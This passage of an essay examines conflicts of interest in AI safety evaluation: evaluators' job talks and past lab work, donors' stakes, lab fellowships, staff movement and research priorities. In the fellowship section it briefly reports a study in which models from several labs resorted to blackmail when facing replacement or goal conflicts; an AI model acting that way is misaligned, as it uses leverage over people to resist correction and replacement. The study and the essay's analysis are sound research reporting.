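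The talks could still have done harm even though they were disclosed. METR's team was small, so one person could have had considerable influence, and the work involved a lot of judgment. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It was 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs.

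There is no evidence that the job talks changed the result. It isn't clear which result Anthropic would have preferred two weeks before its stock-market listing, since rapid progress might have attracted investors but worried regulators. Still, someone who hopes to join a company has a reason not to annoy it.

Two other cases involve past work:

- **Tom Cunningham** left OpenAI for METR and wrote about the move on a personal website in September 2025. Eight months later, METR credited Cunningham with work on evaluations and infrastructure for the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.
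- **Luke Hewitt** advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI listed Hewitt as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Hewitt's website mentions the consulting.

Neither Cunningham nor Hewitt hid the connection to OpenAI, but readers of an evaluation shouldn't have to search its authors' websites to find it. The journal *PNAS* addresses this problem by requiring authors to disclose competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. Cunningham's job at OpenAI clearly falls within such a period. Hewitt's consulting almost certainly does too, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024.

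A similar rule would cost AI evaluators very little. It would require a few more lines in each report and wouldn't exclude anyone.

#### Control by a competitor

AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the company's competitors from doing so. In principle, Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI, and OpenAI could control one that assesses Anthropic. The evaluators would have to disclose any stakes the labs held in them, but the rule on control wouldn't disqualify either one.

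Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Goodfire had announced the investment itself, so OpenAI could easily have known about it. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

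The case therefore shows a gap in the rule, since a lab could gain from a harsh report on its rival, but it doesn't show a hidden conflict. The open letter goes further than AEF-1 here because its signatories didn't want frontier labs in general, presumably including competitors, to own or govern embedded evaluators.

Medicine has a less drastic rule for smaller ties. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. Someone with such a tie can join a panel's discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a conflicted specialist explain a technical method but leave the conclusions to others.

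#### Family and friends

AEF-1 appears to cover shares that an evaluator's spouse or dependant owns directly. But in Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator gives shares to a sister who works at the lab, and none of the checklist's specific questions covers this. The general requirement should cover it, since a sibling's financial interests could affect an evaluator's judgment, but the evaluator would have to recognise the problem without a prompt.

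Funders can also have family ties to labs. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy while married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Questions about the staff who work on an evaluation would not reveal a tie like this.

Some journalists covering AI follow a stricter rule. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. The reporter can write about its competitors, but Transformer will disclose the conflict, though it doesn't disclose friendships.

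METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic if it had to follow the rules for accountants, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. METR's statement isn't specific enough to show whether any of its evaluators have ties that close. It would be more useful for METR to state in each report whether the people who worked on it had such ties to the lab being evaluated.

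#### Hope of future access

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. METR voluntarily acknowledged this sort of pressure in its Hugging Face report.

Nearly every evaluator without a legal right of access hopes the lab will invite it back. It is hard to see how a disclosure standard could address this conflict of interest, since these evaluators would all disclose the same hope. Recusal wouldn't work either, because the replacement would also want to be invited back.

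The open letter's protection from retaliation would help if a lab sued an evaluator or openly punished it, but an evaluator could rarely prove retaliation if a lab let their agreement lapse. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop of Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers had earlier called for similar legal protections.

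#### Donors' stakes

Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The ban on control by the evaluated company doesn't apply to a donor who owns shares in a lab, because the donor isn't the lab. The general requirement could cover the donor's shares, but only if the evaluator knows about them and considers them relevant.

METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs, but it accepts money from Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The funders' respective backers, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR's rule therefore excludes donations from a junior lab engineer with a small shareholding but not from an early investor who may have a much larger one.

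This distinction makes some sense, because an employee's gift would come from the staff whose work METR reviews. METR also publishes its main donors' names, so readers can look up their investments. But it doesn't publish the amounts, so readers can't tell whether a donor with a stake in a lab provides half of METR's budget or 1%.

Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some of these donors had moved their shares into charities. Doing so does remove the donor's personal profit, as it did for Dustin Moskovitz. Bak-Coleman answered that the structure matters more than any one donor's intentions, which is fair as far as the appearance of a conflict is concerned.

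### Where disclosure is not enough

The table sets out which remedies seem proportionate to each conflict.

| Conflict | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A job at the lab in the past four years | Disclosure in the report |
| Past work on the product under evaluation | Disclosure, and no final say on findings about that work |
| Job talks with the lab | Recusal until the talks end |
| Shares in the lab, or a spouse who works there | Recusal |
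| Friends at the lab | Disclosure, with review by colleagues who have no such ties |
| A small stake owned by a competitor | Disclosure |
| Control by the lab or a competitor | A different evaluator |
| A major donor with lab shares | Disclosure of the stake, and other sources of funds |
| Hope of future access | A legal right of access |

Disclosure works best when readers can judge how much a tie matters. A reader who learns that an evaluator left OpenAI three years ago can check whether the report seems lenient, compare it with other reports and allow for some bias. This is much harder when the important evidence is secret. Evaluation organizations whose reports are heavily redacted should therefore recuse staff more readily than those whose data anyone can check.

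Recusal is practical when only one person has a conflict. METR could have moved the evaluator in talks with Anthropic to another project, although a small team might then have lost someone with rare skills. Strict rules on friendship would be much more damaging, since they might exclude most of the people who understand the labs' systems.

Changing staff cannot solve a conflict that comes from an evaluator's main source of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses TÜV, the German inspection organisations that began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model for trusted institutions in place before a disaster. Such a body could put Brundage's rule into practice by collecting fees from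 all the labs and assigning the evaluators itself. It would also reduce the need for donors who own shares in the labs.

A clearinghouse could pay an evaluator to test an unreleased model, but it would need legal powers to make the lab hand the model over. Lawmakers are considering such powers. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits. Lawmakers would also have to decide who is independent enough to carry out the audits. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on this question, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

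A legal mandate can still fail if it is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, if a law gave evaluators access to a lab's finished models but not its training records, they would still need the lab's permission to see the records, and so would still have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

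## Fellowships, hiring and movement of staff

One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, but people often start hoping to work at a lab much earlier, during their training. Newcomers to AI safety usually do a few months of supervised research, perhaps a second fellowship, and then take a job. They may encounter the labs at every step, since lab employees mentor trainees, Anthropic and OpenAI run their own fellowships, and labs pay more than most nonprofits can.

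### Training and mentors

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the program had trained 446 fellows by January 2026. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. A language model screened out weak applications and scored the rest. In the final stage, each group of mentors ranked its own applicants. Lab employees who mentor at MATS therefore help decide who enters the field and what newcomers study.

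MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, but doesn't give the share who work at labs. Some mentors share an application and often run projects together, an arrangement Kidd calls the "Anthropic Megastream". MATS's *Summer 2026* says fellows in the megastream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

Mentors also affect what happens after the programme. Kidd said that to get hired, people now need a good piece of research and a reference from someone the field trusts. In the 2024 survey reported in *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. The most helpful mentors had more experience and more time, and several were safety researchers at labs. If the labs told their staff to stop mentoring, MATS would lose some of its best mentors,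 though it would keep its funding.

### The fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Anthropic Fellows Program has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a project that fits Anthropic's research priorities. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. Anthropic says more than 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. One group tested 16 leading models in a simulated company and found that models from several labs used blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals.

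OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship as a pilot in April 2026. The first cohort was scheduled to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) listed priority areas including safety evaluation, oversight of agents and severe misuse, and expected each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. The announcement didn't give the number of places or the stipend. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* reported the pay and computing budget in the table below, which match Anthropic's.

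| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months, often extended | Four months | Almost five months |
| Places | About 120 offers in summer 2026 | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Not announced |
| Pay | $19,200, plus housing and food | $3,850 a week | Reportedly $3,850 a week |
| Computing | $24,000, with more for technical projects | About $15,000 a month | Reportedly about $15,000 a month |
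| Who sets the topics | Mentors from many organisations, with the fellow | Anthropic's mentors, with the fellow | OpenAI sets priority areas and supplies mentors |
| Hired by the lab that runs it | Does not apply | Over 35% | Too early to know |

On these terms, an Anthropic fellow costs the company about $127,000 in pay and computing, excluding the mentor's time. In return, Anthropic gets research it wanted and four months to assess a possible employee. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full time to work on safety. An earlier advertisement, preserved in Gravityer's *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research*, gave a figure of over 40% for the first cohort. If 35% of 200 fellows joined, that would be about 70 people, a substantial number in a field with about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows find safety work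 elsewhere.

Some of Anthropic's fellowship places are not obviously for safety research. For the cohort starting in January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, as well as AI safety and security. People who train in the first two could easily go on to make models more powerful.

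Neither fellowship relies on special access to models. Anthropic's fellows mostly work with open-weight models and public APIs, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, and OpenAI's fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems. A nonprofit with enough money could therefore host much of the same research. For example, Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety. The lab fellowships also offer close contact with the lab's researchers and a good chance of joining them.

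OpenAI announced its safety fellowship a few hours after the New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment team and its AGI-readiness team, which prepared for very advanced AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* suggested that the timing was awkward. Outside fellows are a poor replacement for an internal team because they can't see unreleased systems, and OpenAI didn't explain how their findings would reach the people who build its products. The fellowship may still be useful, and OpenAI has other safety staff.

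### Where trainees go

The published surveys don't give a reliable breakdown of how many trainees end up at labs, at nonprofits and in government. Most record whether alumni still work on AI safety, a category that includes a researcher at OpenAI as well as one at Redwood.

*Where do AI safety fellows go* has the largest dataset, covering 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. It found them through LinkedIn and assessed, partly with AI tools, whether each still worked in the field. About 80% did, most of them at nonprofits. It separately estimates that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs in jobs outside the safety teams. Because that estimate leaves out fellows on the safety teams, it doesn't show how many trainees go into safety work at the labs.

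| Source | Who it covers | Response or coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 46% replied | 49% in alignment or control jobs, 29% doing independent research, 1.4% making AI more capable |
| MATS survey, third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni | Opt-in, no response rate given | 50% to over 80%, depending on the cohort, at safety nonprofits or companies |
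| *Where do AI safety fellows go* | 647 alumni of nine fellowships | A third to half of all alumni | About 80% in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits |
| MATS website, late 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 | No response rate given | 75% in AI alignment, transparency and security |

These figures probably overstate how many alumni stay in the field, because people who have left have less reason to answer a survey or mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. The dataset includes 218 MATS alumni, fewer than half of the 446 that Kidd counted. It also covers several governance programmes, whose graduates are less likely to want research jobs at labs, so the share at nonprofits might be lower among technical researchers.

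The 2025 survey has a column for frontier labs, but it can't be right. For the latest cohort, it puts 100% of respondents at frontier labs, while the accompanying text says that 50% to over 80% of respondents work at safety nonprofits or companies. None of these sources gives a figure for government employment.

Job categories can also hide what people do. Three alumni in the 2024 survey said they worked on AI capabilities (making models more powerful), though two replied too late to be counted in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability, and one of those two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining".

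### Pay

Kidd estimated in January 2026 that a junior software engineer joining a frontier lab would earn about $350,000 a year. He guessed that mid-level and senior staff made over $1 million, even on safety teams, but said he had no private data on this. He thought METR paid upwards of $300,000 for most roles and perhaps over $1 million for some. For research scientists at FAR.AI, he gave roughly $100,000 to $170,000, which he said might have risen since. He described MATS's own salaries as far below the labs'.

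On Kidd's figures, a FAR.AI scientist at the top of the pay range could double their pay by taking a junior job at a lab. Anthropic's trainees receive a stipend equivalent to about $200,000 a year, more than Kidd's estimate for an established FAR.AI scientist.

Kidd said there was a "nonprofit tax" but no "safety tax", since labs pay safety researchers as much as their other staff. Nonprofits can't offer shares, so a few, such as METR, try to make up some of the difference with higher salaries. This helps them keep good people but makes each researcher much more expensive for their donors.

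Kidd said that organisations had funds and open positions but struggled to find people good enough to justify the time spent managing them. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while FAR.AI was doubling and the whole field was growing by about 25%. If those rates continued, a growing share of safety researchers would work at Anthropic, even without anyone leaving a nonprofit to go there.

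### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) discusses the decision at length, including many of the arguments against it.

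His main reason was that the work suited his skills and might matter a great deal as AI systems become more powerful than people. After years of writing about AI development from a distance, he also wanted to see how it worked in practice. He thinks labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying alarming behaviour in frontier models and sharing credible evidence of danger.

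Carlsmith admitted that the work might matter less than he hoped. Most of the risk may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He also wasn't sure that Anthropic was good for the world, since it may speed up the race to build dangerous AI. He thought its benefits probably outweighed this harm, but he didn't think that settled whether he should work there, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.

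He took seriously the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers. Concentrating them in one company could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise Anthropic and leave other organisations short of staff. His only real answer was that his particular job was better done at Anthropic, and he wrote that he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could write. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he tells the communications staff what he plans to write about AI. These terms are fairly generous, but the approval rule covers Claude's constitution, the subject he'll know most about. He also expected informal pressure from colleagues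 and said he would consider leaving if he couldn't write as he wanted.

The post is critical of his new employer. Carlsmith thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be allowed to impose such a risk. He also wrote that Anthropic was wrong to use secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Carlsmith was a well-known researcher with a job offer, and a 25-year-old applying for a fellowship may not feel as free to criticise the company in public.

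#### Whether people who judge risk should hold shares

A commenter asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares. The commenter argued that someone who may have to judge whether a model is safe should make sure an unfavourable judgment won't cost them a fortune.

An Anthropic employee replied that their shares had very little effect on their decisions. They had pledged half to charity and couldn't remember thinking about the value of the rest when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They thought friends and colleagues were a much stronger influence, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably shaped a person's views far more than shares did. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money was weak evidence. Research on conflicts of interest in medicine supports this objection.

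The employee also argued that giving shares away doesn't remove the conflict if the donor cares about what the charity will do with the money. Even refusing shares would remove only part of the bias, because many colleagues had also pledged shares to similar causes, and the employee would still want Anthropic to prosper for the sake of those causes.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, especially for senior staff, whose decisions could affect the share price most. But he didn't want to turn down so much money lightly. He could donate some of it, and the rest would give him security and freedom to choose his next job, and let him help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about the role.

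He also considered what a company could do:

- It could pay all its employees in cash, which would remove this particular conflict for everyone.
- It could pay only its safety staff in cash, at the same total value.
- It could leave the system alone and expect safety staff to refuse their shares. They would then earn much less than their colleagues, and some good researchers would probably choose other work.

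Paying safety staff the same amount in cash seems the best of these options. They would no longer have a direct financial reason to play down a risk, because a cautious decision wouldn't reduce their savings, and they wouldn't be penalised for choosing safety work. They could still worry about their salaries or about annoying their managers. The main drawback is that the company would need more cash. One commenter also suggested that an employee who shares the loss, and can say "it's not good for mine either", may persuade colleagues better than someone with nothing at stake. That could help internally, but people outside the company would have more reason to trust a safety judgment from someone who owned no shares.

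Much more money is at stake now than at the time of this exchange. At its listing price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, more than seven times its valuation in late 2025, although new shares will have diluted existing holdings. The listing also makes a remedy easier, because once the restrictions on selling end, Anthropic could require its most senior safety staff to sell their shares and hold other assets.

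### Moves out of the labs

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for very advanced AI, left the company in October 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted his warning about companies cutting corners on safety and noted other high-profile exits that year, including Ilya Sutskever's and Mira Murati's. Brundage then co-founded AVERI, an auditing institute that launched in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that the institute is trying to work out how to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarized the idea as companies not grading their own work.

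Brundage's career shows how a lab can train its own critics. Former insiders know what companies record, which claims outsiders could check and where a company might hide a problem. But they can still have ties to a lab after leaving it. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees who, Brundage told The Decoder, "know where the bodies are buried". METR now refuses gifts from frontier lab employees, though in 2025 it was still open to some. AVERI has less need for such a rule because it works on how audits should be done and doesn't assess particular labs, but a company's employees could still prefer some auditing rules to others.

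People in this small field often move between AI labs and outside organizations. Brundage discussed AVERI's closeness to industry on a Lawfare podcast. Lawfare now lists his interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, as a member of Anthropic's staff.

Some people at METR and Britain's AI Security Institute also came from the labs. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute and has since moved to the nonprofit Resolution.

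Carlsmith's former colleagues at Open Philanthropy have gone to both labs and nonprofits. Holden Karnofsky also went to Anthropic, but Ajeya Cotra went to METR, Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research and Tom Davidson to Forethought, another research nonprofit. A few such cases can't establish that people are mostly moving one way, because the apparent direction depends on which cases are chosen.

None of the available datasets measures the net flow of staff between labs, nonprofits and government. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 publicly reported moves between January 2025 and August 2026, all between five AI companies. The fellowship dataset records where trainees went but doesn't track experienced staff. The annual headcounts of the field don't record where people worked before.

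### Whether the labs drain the field

Critics say that labs hire people whom nonprofits and governments need, and that researchers who hope for a lab job will be careful not to offend a future employer.

Barnes illustrated the drain in an online discussion by naming from memory 30 people at Anthropic with several years of experience in technical safety, though she expected to be wrong about one or two. By her count, only two or three of METR's employees had worked full time on technical safety before joining. Another participant thought she was defining safety experience too narrowly and listed over a dozen METR staff who had been involved in the field for years, but they agreed that METR had taken far fewer people than Anthropic.

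Of the 30 people Barnes named, 21 had come from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine from universities or nonprofits, so most of the movement she described was from one lab to another. This weakens the claim that Anthropic has stripped the nonprofits of their staff, but doesn't refute it, because some of the 21 might have joined a nonprofit or a government institute if Anthropic hadn't hired them.

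The second charge is plausible mainly because the labs' fellowships often lead to jobs. When more than a third of fellows are hired, every fellow has a realistic chance and a reason to make a good impression. Many trainees also need a reference from a mentor who works at a lab. A trainee might therefore choose a topic that interests the mentor over one that would embarrass the company, even if no one at the lab discourages criticism.

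Defenders reply that labs build the most dangerous systems, so some safety researchers have to work there. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, only OpenAI's staff could have noticed how the unreleased prototype behaved. It is also hard to turn research into safeguards that work in a real product without making it useless from outside a lab. Karnofsky has argued that a lab can develop cheap safety measures for other companies to copy and try out policies that regulators might later require.

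This is a good argument for having strong safety teams inside labs, but it doesn't show how large they should be. The tenth expert on a lab's team may add much less than the first at a government institute. The argument also applies poorly to the fellowships, since most fellows don't work on a lab's internal systems.

Both sides could be right, since a lab might badly need a researcher and still leave a nonprofit worse off by hiring them. Better evidence is needed to show how much the lab gains and the nonprofit loses.

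To measure the drain, nonprofits and government institutes could publish how many candidates rejected their job offers in favor of a lab, how many staff left for one, and how long the vacancies lasted. Researchers could also list everyone who worked on AI safety in a given month, such as January 2024, and record their employers each year. The critics' case would be stronger if experienced people kept leaving nonprofits and few came back, and much weaker if labs grew mainly by hiring newcomers or one another's staff.

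Defending the movement of safety staff into labs requires evidence of what they achieve there, such as a release that a lab delayed on their advice or a safeguard they designed that other companies adopted. Labs hold most of this information but have a reason to publish only the successes, so an embedded evaluator would be a better source.

It is harder to find out whether the hope of a job softens criticism. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly won a lab fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so later differences in their employers, research topics or willingness to criticise labs would probably come from the fellowship. Comparing fellows with other researchers wouldn't settle the question, because people who already like Anthropic are more likely to apply there. MATS could make a similar comparison with its records, since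 it scored and ranked its applicants in 2026 and knows which of them had mentors from labs.

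## Whether dependence changed what was studied and said

There are few clean tests of bias, such as comparisons between applicants who narrowly won lab fellowships and those who narrowly missed them. The evidence for or against bias therefore comes mostly from what the field has studied and what people in it have said publicly.

If dependence on the labs has biased the field, one would expect that:

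- research useful to the labs has crowded out other topics;
- critical findings about the labs are rarer or milder than they should be;
- the groups with the closest ties to a lab criticise it least.

Each pattern could also have an innocent cause. Researchers may choose a topic the labs like because they think it matters most, and a report may be mild because the model is fairly safe. People may have sought close ties to a lab because they already admired it. The patterns are therefore only suggestive unless people with different ties have studied the same question.

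### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and three colleagues compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used a language model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. They split credit for joint papers equally among the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

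The companies produced 383 of the 1,178 safety papers, or about a third. Their share of the whole field's papers was probably lower, since the sample leaves out most universities. But across all the generative AI papers, the companies wrote 30% and received 60% of the citations. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. A lab can therefore influence what outsiders study just by publishing on a problem. Citations don't measure bias, though. People may cite a lab's paper because it is good, or because it describes a model that millions of people use.

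The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias almost entirely to universities. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has argued that Anthropic's safety policies have always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

To measure how much research dealt with harm in everyday use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight subjects. Together, the eight subjects accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

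| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of universities' papers | Share of companies' papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
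| Audits, disclosure and standards | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The gap is clearest in medicine and misinformation, where the companies' share was less than half the universities'. On hallucinations and coding errors, the companies' share was twice the universities'. The shares were almost equal on sycophancy and persuasion, and on audits and disclosure, although a company might prefer silence on all of these. So the figures poorly fit the theory that companies avoid whatever might embarrass them. The numbers are also so small that three more company papers on sycophancy would have put the companies ahead.

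Universities have no chatbots to protect, yet they also published little on these subjects. The labs may be steering university research away from them by withholding data, without paying or threatening anyone. A researcher studying how chatbots affect people's medical decisions, for example, would ideally examine real conversations, but the companies keep those records to themselves. Strauss and colleagues point out that the records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and so expose a company to lawsuits. They propose giving approved academics limited samples, accredited auditors more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators the power to demand the rest.

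Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks. The two are hard to separate. Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley did much to develop that philosophy in universities, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. An academic who works on alignment today may be following the labs or the ideas that shaped them. The study also found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, so any influence the companies have on academics probably doesn't come mainly through shared projects.

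The data end in March 2025, before most of the recent growth in philanthropic funding and embedded evaluation. They also seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, almost three-quarters of the study's total for OpenAI's other work. More seriously, the study leaves out nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, so it can't show whether groups that rely on the labs choose different topics from groups that don't.

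The Omidyar Network, one of the study's funders, had bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares. Owning them evidently didn't stop it from funding research that accuses Anthropic and its rivals of neglecting serious harm.

### How far the medical evidence applies

Medicine has much better evidence about the effects of sponsorship. Researchers have compared large numbers of drug and device studies and found that manufacturer-funded studies favour the manufacturer's product more often than other studies do. Bak-Coleman links to a review of this research by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. These findings are a good reason to be suspicious of ties between labs and evaluators, but they can't show the size of the effect in AI, or even its direction.

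Medical researchers can compare studies of a drug funded by its manufacturer with studies of the same drug funded by others. An unreleased AI model may have only one or two outside evaluators, all working with the lab's permission, so there is no independent group to compare them with.

It is also much harder to tell what a lab wants from an evaluation than what a drug company wants from a trial. A lab would presumably like to hear that its safeguards work. But a report that its model is alarmingly capable might impress investors or strengthen the case for rules the lab supports. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic might not know whether to exaggerate a model's abilities or play them down.

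The ties also differ. A drug company often pays for a trial and helps design it, whereas METR takes no fee, and Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic gives Anthropic no say over Coefficient's grants. But a lab can close a researcher's account, while a drug company usually can't stop a hospital from studying a medicine already on sale.

Unpublished results are harder to detect in AI than in drug research. Drug companies must register many of their trials, so researchers can notice when a trial finishes and its results are never published. Outsiders have no comparable list of the labs' evaluations. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back research for competitive reasons. Outsiders cannot tell whether any papers it withheld were more worrying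 than those it published.

The comparison would be easier with models that are already public. For example, researchers could ask evaluators with and without ties to each company to rate the danger in records of how several models behaved, both with and without the companies' names. If evaluators with ties to Anthropic rated its models as less dangerous than other evaluators did, but only when the names were shown, that would be good evidence of bias.

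Some of the most direct evidence of pressure on findings comes from inside a lab. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported the explanation of Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate such policies, that the earlier commitments had created pressure to understate models' abilities in internal risk assessments. Outside evaluators might come under similar pressure if their findings could halt a release. Dropping the promise reduced the pressure at Anthropic, because a worrying finding no longer commits the company to a pause. This may make its assessments more honest, but it also makes them less likely to halt development.

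### Public criticism of Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even though the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

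The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said only that it had "joined" the coalition, but six days later *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) said that CAIS had led it. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November, and by 24 November there were more than 1,000.

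The signatories otherwise disagree widely about AI. They include leaders of PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Nobel laureates, Fields medallists, novelists and the psychologist Steven Pinker also signed.

Most of these people risked little by signing. A professor of pure mathematics doesn't need Anthropic's money or jobs, and can usually do without special access to its models. Their signatures therefore reveal almost nothing about whether people who do need these things feel free to speak. Three of the signatories had more at stake:

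- **Geoffrey Irving** is chief scientist of Resolution, which has a large grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main backers have a stake in Anthropic.
- **Nate Soares** is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.
- **Thomas Wolf** co-founded Hugging Face, which had been in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

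Irving and Soares show that people who rely on donors with stakes in Anthropic can still attack the company in public. But the donors decide whether to renew those people's grants, and Moskovitz's public worries and Tallinn's earlier support for critics suggest that neither donor is especially protective of Anthropic. Wolf had a more direct reason to be tactful, but Hugging Face's main business is hosting open models, which doesn't require Anthropic's permission and might suffer from strict rules on releasing models.

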